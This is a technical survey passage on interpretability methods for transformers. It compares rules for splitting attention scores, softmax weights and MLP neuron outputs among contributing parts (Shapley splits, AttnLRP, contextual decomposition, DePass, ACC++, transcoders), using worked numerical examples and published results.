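To explain why a head attends where it does, Kamath and colleagues go back to the query-key score. If the query is a sum of parts q₁, q₂, … and the key is a sum of parts k₁, k₂, …, then

q · k = Σₐ Σ_b qₐ · k_b

Each term in the expansion pairs one part of the query with one part of the key. In their method, the parts are features from a sparse autoencoder, a bias, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. The expansion is exact once the normalizer is frozen.

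Suppose that part A writes 3 to the query and 2 to the key, while part B writes 1 to the query and −1 to the key. The score is (3 + 1)(2 − 1) = 4, and it has four pair terms:

| | A in the key (2) | B in the key (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| A in the query (3) | 6 | −3 |
| B in the query (1) | 2 | −1 |

Multiplying out the brackets always gives these same four numbers, so an analyst needs a splitting rule only when they want one number for A and one for B.

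Adding along the rows credits each part for its contribution to the query, which gives A 3 and B 1. Adding down the columns credits each part for its contribution to the key, which gives A 8 and B −4. The Shapley split gives each part its own product plus half the sum of the two mixed terms, so A gets 6 − ½ = 5.5 and B gets −1 − ½ = −1.5. AttnLRP divides the score the same way because it splits it equally between query and key.

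B therefore supports the attention under one rule and opposes it under the other two. Each number describes a real effect of B. Removing B from the query would lower the score from 4 to 3, removing it from the key would raise the score from 4 to 8, and removing it from both would raise the score from 4 to 6.

The problem disappears if the labels include positions. The query comes from one position and the key usually from another, so "A at position 9" and "A at position 4" can count as separate parts. The problem remains when the labels are input tokens, as in the token version of DePass, because information from one token can reach both the query and the key.

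Collapsing the pairs can also hide how a head works. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads that find "Sue", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Independently, a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the query matches the same kind of feature in the key. The cross terms between these two matches are small. If each match contributed 6 and each cross term 0, the row and column totals would all be 6. They would also be 6 if all four terms were 3, so the totals alone are not enough to tell that the head looks for two separate things.

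They also tested whether such pairs affect the output. After a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". They scaled down the features for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token, but only in the keys of a chosen set of about 3 to 10% of heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because the frozen heads could no longer compensate.

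*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already expanded attention scores in features, using GPT-2 small. Its method first traces an output back through the values with the attention patterns frozen, then expands the scores of the heads that mattered. In one text the word "WebM" occurs twice, and the model predicts the second "M" from the second "Web". The first step showed that features of the earlier "M" supplied most of the input to the feature that predicts the letter. The second step showed that the head attended to the earlier "M" because a "Web" feature in the query matched a "previous token was Web" feature in the key.

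Ge and colleagues' team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since added attention nodes to Anthropic's type of graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

In real models, biases in the query and key matrices produce their own pair terms, which need labels. Kamath and colleagues found that the query's bias often interacts with name features in the key, so some heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

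GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so position is simply another part. Many newer models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score is still a sum over pairs of parts, but the rotation changes the size of every term without being a part itself, which makes position harder to label. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for transformers have ignored positional encoding and therefore violate conservation.

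The two-step procedure measures effects through the values in units of the output and effects through the attention pattern in units of the attention score, without comparing the two. To rank a query's contribution against a value's, an analyst also has to carry the parts through the softmax.

### What a part does alone

Hsu and colleagues do this in contextual decomposition for transformers, which divides every activation into a chosen part β and the remainder γ. When searching for circuits, they usually start with β as a head's actual output minus its mean output, and γ as the mean. The two parts then go through an attention head as follows.

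1. The query, key and value matrices act on β and γ separately. Any bias is shared in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two results, which gives q_β and q_γ, k_β and k_γ, and v_β and v_γ.
2. The chosen part of each score is s_β = q_β · k_β / √d, where d is the length of the key vector. The rest is the actual score s minus s_β.
3. The chosen part of the attention pattern is A_β = softmax(s_β). The rest is softmax(s) − A_β.
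4. The chosen part of the weighted average is A_β v_β. The rest is the actual average minus this product.
5. The output matrix acts on both results separately, as in step 1.

The chosen part thus includes its own query-key product, softmax and value, and the rest includes every interaction. In the example, A alone has a score of 6, which leaves −2 for the rest, while B alone has a score of −1, which leaves 5 for the rest.

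Hsu and colleagues report an average ROC AUC of 97% on three tasks with manually discovered circuits, which means that a head in the manual circuit ranks above a head outside it about 97% of the time.

Even so, the equations describe some of these circuits poorly. An S-Inhibition head changes the query of a Name Mover head at the last position, but not the keys at the two names. Its query-key product is therefore zero at those positions, and step 2 assigns its effect on the scores to the rest. The S-Inhibition head can still get credit by another route, since the Name Mover can attend to the last position and pick up the signal as a value. The relevance measure may also raise the head's rank, because between two heads inside the model it compares the total size of β with that of γ and ignores direction. A head can therefore rank high even though most of its credit comes from the wrong route.

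Parts that act only through the values also lose credit. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one of ten positions, and the chosen part supplies the value at that position but adds nothing to any attention score. The part's scores are then all zero, so their softmax gives every position a weight of 0.1. The method credits the part with 0.1 times its value, whereas freezing the attention pattern would credit it with 0.9 times its value.

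### Softmax compares positions

The weight of 0.1 appears because softmax does not return zero when its inputs are zero. It responds only to differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels:

exp(sⱼ + c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + c) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Softmax turns the scores (2, 0) for two positions into the weights (0.881, 0.119). Suppose these scores are the sum of two parts, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first part raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change the weights, whether it is added before or after the second part. All of the preference for the first position comes from the second part.

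Yet softmax of the first part alone is (0.5, 0.5), so contextual decomposition credits that part with a weight of 0.5 at each position. If the analyst chooses the second part instead, it gets (0.881, 0.119). Together, the two credits exceed the actual weights by (0.5, 0.5), which is the softmax of zero scores. Subtracting this reference from each credit, as the remainder rule does for a neuron, leaves the first part with zero and the second with (0.381, −0.381). The (0.5, 0.5) then has to be labeled separately, like a bias.

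The ratio rule fails here for a different reason. At the first position, each part supplies half of the score, so the rule would give the irrelevant part half of the 0.881 attention weight. At the second position, the contributions are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the ratio is undefined.

Integrated gradients from zero handles the example correctly. If a part contributes pⱼ to the score at position j, scaling the part up slightly changes the weight there at the rate

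Aⱼ (pⱼ − Σₖ Aₖ pₖ)

The bracket compares the part's contribution at position j with its attention-weighted average contribution. A part that adds the same amount at every position has a bracket of zero along the whole path, so it gets no credit. The other part gets (0.381, −0.381).

A large pair term can therefore be irrelevant to the attention pattern. For example, in a model without rotated queries and keys, the bias of the key matrix adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so it never affects the pattern, however large its terms are. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because a list of pair terms at the attended position does not explain why the head ignored the other positions. They had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory terms at those other positions.

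Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the other positions from the start. Their method, ACC++, is meant to find which upstream components made a head attend from one position to another. It first combines the head's query and key matrices into one, then uses singular value decomposition to break this matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. A candidate is the output of one component along one direction. Each candidate adds some amount to the score at each position, and the amounts at a position sum exactly to its score.

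ACC++ then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight itself. It removes candidates from the largest contribution to the smallest, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit. The method treats the query and key sides separately, so it doesn't have to merge credits such as B's 1 and −4. It also works with biases and rotated positions, because it builds both into the token vectors before computing the score.

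The circuits are much smaller than those from the group's earlier method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. On the indirect object task, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to removing spurious components that were included because of the linear approximation. But they also stopped choosing components and directions independently when defining candidates, so the totals combine the effects of both changes.

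The circuits are also small partly because of the stopping rule. ACC++ stops adding candidates once the attention weight falls below the threshold, even if some of the remaining ones also raised the score. Removing the selected signals is therefore enough to bring the weight below the threshold, but other signals may also have supported the attention. Franco and colleagues checked that the selected signals matter for the task. Removing them often measurably affected performance, while the residual stream kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original.

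### AttnLRP's softmax rule

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sends credit backward through the whole attention head. It splits credit equally at the product of attention weights and values, so the weights receive half. It then needs a rule for passing this half from the weights to the scores.

They approximated softmax by a straight line at the actual scores. The weight Aⱼ has two kinds of derivative:

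∂Aⱼ/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)

∂Aⱼ/∂sᵢ = −AⱼAᵢ for i ≠ j

In the linear approximation, score i contributes its derivative times sᵢ to the weight Aⱼ. If Rⱼ is the credit that arrives at Aⱼ, the score gets the same fraction of Rⱼ as it contributes to Aⱼ. From its own weight it gets sᵢ(1 − Aᵢ)Rᵢ, and from each other weight it gets −sᵢAᵢRⱼ. Adding these gives

credit for sᵢ = sᵢ (Rᵢ − Aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* observes, this is the same as gradient times input for the softmax.

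The credits for all the scores add up to

Σᵢ sᵢRᵢ − (Σᵢ Aᵢsᵢ)(Σⱼ Rⱼ)

which generally differs from the incoming total Σⱼ Rⱼ. If all the scores are zero, for instance, they get no credit, however much arrived at the weights. The missing amount belongs to the constant term of the linear approximation. Achtibat and colleagues keep this term as a hidden bias, because softmax returns 1/n for n scores of zero and some of its output therefore does not come from the scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally. That is true only if the hidden bias counts as a recipient of credit.

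The loss can be substantial. Take a head with a query of 1, keys of 2 and 0, and values of 1 and 0. Its scores are again (2, 0), and its output is 0.881. The equal split gives 0.440 to the first value and 0.440 to the first attention weight. Of the credit at the weight, the softmax rule passes on

2 × 0.440 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.105

to the score, which the query and the key share equally. The remaining 0.335, well over a third of the output, stays with the hidden bias.

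Now let both values be 1. The output is 1 whatever the attention pattern is, so the scores should get no credit, and the rule gives them none. But the equal split leaves the values with only 0.5, and the other 0.5 goes to the hidden bias. Freezing the pattern would give the values all the credit. At every head, AttnLRP halves the credit that passes through the values, but not the credit that bypasses the head along the residual stream.

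Assigning the missing credit to the scores causes worse problems. Earlier LRP methods either spread the constant term evenly over the scores or passed each weight's credit unchanged to its own score. Both rules can give credit to a score of zero. The next step divides that credit by the score to share it between query and key, so the result can become extremely large. On a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, these two rules gave credits of up to 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. A third option leaves out the constant term and rescales the other terms, but this can reverse the signs of the credits.

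A different reference for the attention weights would avoid the loss. The equal split at the product treats an absent weight as zero, although softmax never returns zero. If "absent" instead means an even pattern of ½ and ½, Sun and Sundararajan's formula for a product credits the first value with (0.5 + 0.881)/2 = 0.690 and the first weight with (0.881 − 0.5)/2 = 0.190. Integrated gradients can pass all of the 0.190 on to the scores. When both values are 1, the two values together get the full output. This approach assumes that a head without information would attend evenly, which may not be true of a trained head.

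The straight-line approximation is also inaccurate for scores far from zero. With scores of (10, 0), the first position gets almost all the attention. The rule passes less than 0.05% of the first weight's credit to the score, because the softmax is nearly flat there. But if that score were zero, the weight would fall from almost 1 to 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this saturation and point out that credit can still flow through the values.

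*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes a second case, in which the scores are large but similar. With scores of (10, 10), each weight is 0.5. If the first weight receives one unit of credit, the rule gives 5 to the first score and −5 to the second, even though the weight can change by at most 0.5 in either direction.

Experiments provide only limited support for sending credit through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues tested whether the token with the most credit lay inside the correct answer to a reading question. For Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP succeeded on 96% of questions, compared with 50% for CP-LRP, which freezes the attention pattern. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap in Mixtral to its additional layers, which use softmax to choose between several MLPs and multiply activations together. They describe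 Flan-T5 as having only standard attention layers. They recommend skipping the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters. Studies that remove tokens from the input give conflicting results about which method is better.

### Sharing credit between query, key and value

AttnLRP gives the query and the key less credit than the value partly because the equal split depends on how a product of three factors is grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows this with linear attention, which has no softmax. Linear attention can compute a head's output as (QKᵀ)V, which gives half of the credit to the values, or as Q(KᵀV), which gives half to the queries. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the two orders produced pixel credits that were not fully correlated.

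In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) avoid this dependence by dividing a head's contribution among query, key and value in one step. They use pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and call one clean and the other corrupted. They then run each answer alone ("Paris" and "Rome") through the model and use the difference between the two final vectors as the direction of interest. A head's importance S is how much the difference in its output between the two prompts points in this direction.

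They then recompute the head with every mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, for example with a clean query but a corrupted key and value. There are 2³ = 8 mixtures. Writing S with the clean inputs as a subscript, the Shapley share of the query is

⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

The key and value shares have the same form as the query share, and the three add up to the difference between the head's fully clean and fully corrupted outputs. Each mixture goes through the actual softmax, so the softmax doesn't need to be approximated.

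The small head from the AttnLRP example shows how far the rules differ. "Key" and "Value" cover both positions.

| Rule | Query | Key | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Gradient times input | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.881 | 1.301 |
| AttnLRP | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.440 | 0.545 |
| Shapley split, all inputs zero in the reference | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.881 |
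| Shapley split, only the query differs (−1 instead of 1) | 0.762 | 0 | 0 | 0.762 |

The last row uses a corrupted prompt as the reference, with the query reversed and the keys and values unchanged. Attention moves to the other position, the output falls from 0.881 to 0.119, and the query gets credit for the entire difference. Freezing the attention pattern gives the query no credit for the same computation, because a frozen split describes what the head copied rather than what made its output differ between the two prompts.

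For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Saurez and colleagues found that the query had the largest share in Name Mover heads. This agrees with the path patching results of Wang and colleagues. S-Inhibition heads depended most on their keys.

The method turns these shares into edges by dividing each share among the upstream components. For the key, it projects every component's output onto the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome" in the head's key space, and gives each component its fraction of the total. This is a ratio rule, so the fractions can become very large when components nearly cancel. It also loses the pair terms, because it records how much a component contributed to the key but not which part of the query that component matched.

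The resulting circuits came close in performance to those found by gradient-based methods. The MIB benchmark measures the gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, where lower is better. On the indirect object task, the gap in GPT-2 small was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for edge attribution patching. In Llama 3.2-1B, both methods scored 0.02. Saurez and colleagues looked only at the final token position and ignored normalization, and they attribute some of the remaining gap to these simplifications. They did not repeat the search with credit split equally among query, key and value, so it is unknown whether the Shapley shares improved the circuits.

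## Carrying the parts through an MLP

After attention, the parts at each position enter the MLP, where they meet thousands of activation functions at once. Most published methods treat each neuron as a separate function of a sum:

1. Multiply each part of the normalized vector by W_up. Entry n of the result is the amount that the part adds to neuron n's input.
2. Apply a splitting rule at each neuron, which gives part k the credit cₖₙ.
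3. Multiply each part's list of credits by W_down. If vₙ is the vector that neuron n writes, part k gets Σₙ cₖₙvₙ.
4. Add this vector to the same part in the residual stream.

Only the second step involves a choice. If the rule multiplies every part at neuron n by the same number θₙ, the MLP acts on every part of this input as the same matrix, W_down diag(θ) W_up. The ratio rule and the tangent line both work this way, but the Shapley split does not.

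### Leaving the MLP whole

Analysts can avoid the choice by treating the MLP's output as a new part. Mickus, Paperno and Constant did this in their decomposition of BERT, which has a single term for all MLP outputs. This is enough to compare MLPs with attention heads, but it doesn't let analysts trace a prediction through an MLP back to words.

Mickus and Vázquez compared this approach with one that uses the tangent line to split the MLP's output. They studied the decoders of six translation models, which are the parts that write the translation. For each model, they measured how closely changes in the direction of the target-language term followed changes in translation quality during training. Both decompositions add up to the same vectors, but they supported different conclusions. With the MLP left whole, the relation was unusually weak for the model trained on Indo-European languages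 and second strongest for one of the Russian models. With the MLP split, it was second strongest for the Indo-European model and weakest for that Russian model.

This disagreement arises partly because the two decompositions define the target-language term differently. In the first, it contains only the outputs of attention to the target text, while in the second it contains everything traced to that text, including a share of every MLP's output.

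Modarressi and colleagues measured how much worse token scores are when a method ignores the MLP. They added the MLP to their earlier method, GlobEnc, which had left it out. They then masked the words with the highest scores and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. Adding the MLP increased this fall from 0.307 to 0.326 on movie reviews and from 0.498 to 0.533 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. DecompX reached 0.627 and 0.703, but it also carries whole vectors between layers and includes the classifier at the end of the model. Most of its advantage over GlobEnc therefore comes from something other than how it treats the activation function.

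### Three methods that use straight lines

DecompX applies the ratio rule, so all the parts at a neuron share one line through the origin. Modarressi and colleagues considered giving each part its own slope, which might follow the curve more closely, but thought this would need more justification. Their derivation assumes that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. GELU violates the second assumption for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because the values there are small. The violation does not affect the signs of the credits, because the line's slope is Φ(s), which is always positive.

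Kobayashi and colleagues get the same slopes from integrated gradients, but use them to study one layer at a time. They measure a token's influence by the length of its vector and compare the resulting token-to-token maps before and after each component. On a scale where 0 means the ranking of influences stays the same, the MLP changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The MLP often strengthened links between pieces of the same word or phrase.

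The residual connection and the next normalization undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP along the residual stream was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. The normalization also shrank the few coordinates in which the MLP's output was largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains, the MLP's effect fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. A map taken directly after the MLP can therefore exaggerate how much the choice of splitting rule matters later. Vector lengths also hide cancellation, since two large parts pointing in opposite directions both look influential.

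Oh and Schuler use the tangent line instead in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023). They add the tangent's intercept, −0.242 in the GELU example, to a separate "bias-like" term that also collects the model's actual biases. They call the decomposition exact, and the total is exact for any activation function that has a slope at the point where the tangent is taken.

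But the tangent's intercept depends on the input, so the bias-like term is not constant and can contain information that came from the tokens. For example, GELU reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75. The tangent is flat there, so the neuron's entire output is assigned to the bias-like term.

Oh and Schuler score a token by subtracting its contribution from the logits and recomputing the probability of the next word. This requires only one run of the model. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes, so they measure something different. These experiments cannot show whether the tangent is better than the line through the origin, because they used a small OPT model with ReLU activations, for which the two lines are the same.

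### DePass: a softmax over the parts

Hong and colleagues chose a rule of a different kind for DePass. The method records one ordinary run of the model and then carries the parts forward with the normalizers and attention patterns frozen. At each neuron, it takes the dot product aₖ of part k with the neuron's input weights. Part k then gets the following fraction of the neuron's output:

αₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

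The method multiplies this fraction by the neuron's activation and output vector, and adds the result to part k. After the last layer, each part's score is its dot product with the answer's unembedding vector.

In the GELU example, the fractions are 0.953 and 0.047, so the credits are 0.801 and 0.040. The part equal to −1 gets positive credit, although removing it would raise the neuron's output from 0.841 to 1.954. No part can get negative credit from a neuron with a positive output. A token's score can be negative only through neurons that have negative outputs or whose output weights oppose the answer.

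The softmax rule also gives an odd result when a neuron's output is negative. If the parts are 2 and −3, the GELU of their sum is −0.159. The rule assigns −0.158 of this to the 2, which raised the neuron's input, and only −0.001 to the −3, which lowered it.

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues compare the softmax with two alternatives. The min-shifted rule subtracts the smallest contribution from each contribution and then divides by the total, so the smallest part always gets nothing. The linear rule is the same as the ratio rule. The table also shows what each rule does when a third part contributes 0 to the neuron.

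| Rule | Parts 2 and −1 | Parts 2, −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.801, 0.040 | 0.710, 0.035, 0.096 |
| Min-shifted | 0.841, 0 | 0.631, 0, 0.210 |
| Linear | 1.683, −0.841 | 1.683, −0.841, 0 |

Softmax and min-shifted shares both give credit to a part that does nothing, which violates the dummy axiom. With one part per token, this can happen often because many tokens contribute almost nothing to a given neuron. Tokens after the current position contribute exactly zero because attention is causal, so the code has to exclude them from the sum.

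One of the paper's examples may show the effect. It traces a "climate change" feature at the word "climate", where the feature's activation is 35.25. The words "the", "relationship" and "between" each get exactly 1.4844 of the credit. A softmax would give equal credit to parts near zero, although rounding may also have contributed to the identical values.

The softmax is also sensitive to scale. Parts of 0.2 and −0.1 get fractions of 0.57 and 0.43, close to an even split, while for parts of 20 and −10, the first part's fraction is almost 1. The printed formula computes aₖ before normalization, although the neuron receives the normalized vector. A common scale factor would cancel in linear shares, but it changes the softmax fractions.

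The total score also depends on how the tokens are grouped. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the separate scores for the name's five tokens add up to 7.35. When Hong and colleagues treated each of the two names as one part from the start, the total was 5.97. The linear rule would have given the same total both times, since everything else in the method is linear.

### What the masking test can show

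The comparison used Llama-2-7B and about 1,000 factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Hong and colleagues ranked the tokens by score, removed some of them, and ran the model on the rest. The figures are average changes in the probability of the original answer.

| Rule | Top 10% masked | Top 20% masked | Bottom 50% masked | Bottom 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 87.1% | 81.6% | 43.5% |
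| Min-shifted | 64.8% | 73.6% | 87.7% | 54.9% |
| Linear | 59.4% | 66.8% | 92.3% | 71.6% |

Masking the top 10% of tokens as ranked by the softmax rule lowered the answer's probability by 80.8%, compared with 59.4% for the linear rule. With a good ranking, masking the lowest-scoring tokens should have little effect, and the softmax rule did best on this test too. Hong and colleagues say the rule began as a heuristic, and they rely on these results to justify it.

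In the last column, masking the tokens that the linear rule scored lowest changed the probability more than masking those it scored highest. The rule may have mistakenly given important tokens large negative scores. It is also possible that some low-scoring tokens really worked against the answer, so removing them raised its probability. The test would count that correct result as an error, because its formula takes the absolute value of each change. The published averages do not separate the two cases.

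The test has other limits as a way to choose a splitting rule. It uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a neuron's output should be split 95 to 5 or 70 to 30. The prompts are short, so 10% of the tokens is often only one token. Removing a token also changes the attention patterns and normalizers that DePass holds fixed, so a ranking can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the MLP. The results do support the practical claim that, for this model and these prompts, the softmax version of DePass is better than the linear version at finding the token the answer depends on most.

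### When large parts nearly cancel

The linear rule probably ranks tokens poorly in part because of cancellation. Suppose a GELU neuron receives 10 from one part and −9.9 from another. The sum is 0.1 and the output is 0.054. The parts' shares of the sum are 100 and −99, so the ratio rule gives them credits of 5.40 and −5.34. After many such neurons, a token's score is a small difference between large numbers.

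These credits are large, but none can exceed its part in magnitude, because the rule multiplies each part by Φ(s), which lies between 0 and 1. Their size also partly reflects a real interaction between the parts. The Shapley split gives 5.03 and −4.97, because the first part alone would produce an output of 10 and the second suppresses nearly all of it. The softmax gives the first part 0.054 and the second almost nothing, which keeps the scores stable but hides the suppression.

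The multiplier does explode when the denominator omits a term in the neuron's input, usually the bias. For example, if the parts are 2 and −1.99 and the bias is 1, the neuron outputs GELU(1.01), or about 0.852. The parts sum to only 0.01, so dividing the whole output between them in proportion multiplies each by about 85. The table compares several remedies.

| Rule | Credit for 2 | Credit for −1.99 | Credit for the bias | Total |
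|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, bias left out | 170.4 | −169.6 | none | 0.852 |
| Same, with 0.1 added to the denominator | 15.5 | −15.4 | none | 0.077 |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.427 | 0.425 | none | 0.852 |
| Softmax | 0.837 | 0.015 | none | 0.852 |
| Proportional, bias included | 1.688 | −1.679 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Average slope, starting at the bias | 2.169 | −2.158 | 0.841 | 0.852 |

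Adding a constant to the denominator, as is common in LRP, reduces the credits but loses 91% of the output in this case. Setting a minimum for the denominator causes a similar loss. Splitting the output by absolute values or by a softmax preserves the total but gives positive credit to a part that lowers the output. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative parts as two groups, avoids both problems but needs several evaluations of the activation function.

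The last row uses integrated gradients with the bias present in the reference. If b is the bias and s the full input, part i gets

xᵢ · (g(s) − g(b)) / (s − b)

and the bias keeps g(b). The fraction is the average slope of g between b and s. GELU's slope always lies between −0.13 and 1.13, so the multiplier cannot explode, and when s equals b the slope at that point replaces the fraction.

### Where to put the bias

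The MLPs in BERT and GPT-2 have biases, unlike Llama's. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the bias as a separate part. DecompX distributes the bias over the tokens by absolute dot product, as it does at normalization. In their LSTM work, Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first when ordering the parts.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two parts. Suppose two ReLU neurons add their outputs to the same logit. Part A adds 3 to the input of the first neuron, which has a bias of −2, and part B adds 2 to the input of the second, which has no bias. The neurons output 1 and 2, so the logit is 3.

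| Treatment of the bias, with the ratio rule in the first two rows | A | B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of its own | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Spread by absolute dot product | 1 | 2 | none |
| First in the order | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A ranks above B if the analyst keeps the bias separate, but below B under the other two treatments. Removing A lowers the logit by 1 and removing B lowers it by 2, so B has the larger effect.

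Spreading the bias across parts does not always match the effect of removing a part. If a neuron has a bias of 1 and a single part also contributes 1, the output is 2. Spreading credits the part with all 2, but removing it lowers the output only to 1. DecompX also computes one share per token for the whole bias vector. If the second neuron above had a bias of −1, this method would assign three quarters of it to A, even though A adds nothing to that neuron. Placing the bias first avoids both errors, and the average-slope formula keeps the computation small even with many parts.

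When Modarressi and colleagues dropped the biases from DecompX for BERT, the masking test of its word rankings gave nearly the same results. In the example they print, the order of the words also stayed the same, but the scores no longer added up to the prediction and the separator token received too much weight. The choice therefore matters more to someone who reads the sizes and signs of the scores than to someone who needs only the top few words.

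### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder imitates an MLP with sparse features. From the MLP's input x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ux + b) and ŷ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, U and D are learned matrices, and b and c are biases. Training minimizes the difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output y, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

Once the analyst knows which features are active, the contributions are linear. An active feature's ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the feature's activation is the sum of the contributions to that input. With the normalizer folded into the weights, an earlier feature i contributes zᵢ(uⱼ · Dᵢ) to a later feature j at the same position. Here Dᵢ is the vector that feature i writes to the residual stream, and uⱼ is the row of U that feature j uses to read it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural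 Networks* (2026), the formula holds because the residual stream adds its components and the transcoder is linear in its active features.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the formula to separate the activation zᵢ, which changes with the input, from the connection uⱼ · Dᵢ, which stays the same apart from the frozen normalizer. Credit that moves between positions also passes through a frozen attention pattern.

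If the analyst fixed the set of active neurons in a ReLU MLP, the MLP would be just as linear as the transcoder. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two architectures look alike and attribute the transcoder's advantage to sparsity, which is meant to leave a few interpretable units. For models with GELU or gated MLPs, the transcoder also replaces a curved function with a piecewise linear one.

Fixing the active set doesn't resolve the original ambiguity, though. If a transcoder feature computes ReLU(a + b − 1) with a = b = 1, its incoming contributions are 1, 1 and −1, the same credits the ratio rule gives when the bias is its own part. They don't show that the feature needs both a and b in order to activate. A part that keeps a feature inactive gets no credit for doing so, because inactive features are not in the graph. Ge and colleagues likewise claim linearity only for direct connections,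 because every feature on a longer path has its own ReLU.

The transcoders described so far each approximate one MLP. Anthropic's attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), cross-layer transcoders need fewer active features for the same accuracy but take more compute to train and use more memory.

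### The cost of the replacement's error

A transcoder only approximates the MLP's output, so an analyst who wants the contributions to add up to the actual output has to include the error y − ŷ as another part. The error depends on the input, but the graph has no edges leading into it, so attribution that reaches the error can't be traced back any further. Ge and colleagues remove these error nodes from their circuits because no one can interpret them, even though they help the model's performance.

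A transcoder with a small output error may also compute that output differently from the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by comparing the transcoder's matrix of derivatives with the MLP's. These matrices describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same up to scale, was about 0.3 for transcoders on Gemma 3 4B in the layer studied most closely. A transcoder can therefore reproduce an MLP's output fairly well and still give a misleading account of which parts the output depends on.

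Most of that similarity came from features that closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. These features reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached only 0.05. The others were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about a million features each, the two shared only 22,000. This is close to the 20,480 units they count in the MLP, where each neuron counts once for positive and once for negative activations. A circuit that runs through features outside this stable group might not appear in another training run.

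They also tried keeping only the most active of the MLP's own neurons at each position. With a linear map trained to correct the output, this method kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, but it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how much the replacement changes the model's behaviour.

Neurons also have disadvantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that responds specifically to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never was. Analysts who use neurons also need a splitting rule again. Shabalin and Piotrowski used RelP for their neuron graphs, which applies the half rule at the gate. Their tests of the derivatives cover only small changes, so they do not establish how well a transcoder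 predicts the effect of removing a whole part.

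## How the circuit changes with the rule

Changing the splitting rule changes the circuit when it moves the score of a component or edge across the analyst's cutoff, which can happen even at a single neuron.

### One neuron, three circuits

Suppose three earlier components, a, b and c, write 4, −3 and 1 to a ReLU neuron, which outputs ReLU(4 − 3 + 1) = 2. The analyst keeps every edge whose credit has an absolute value of at least 1. The last column gives the neuron's output if the analyst then sets the discarded components to zero.

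| Rule | a | b | c | Edges kept | Output of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 4 | −3 | 1 | a, b, c | 2 |
| Shapley split | 2.83 | −1.67 | 0.83 | a, b | 1 |
| What each produces alone | 4 | 0 | 1 | a, c | 5 |

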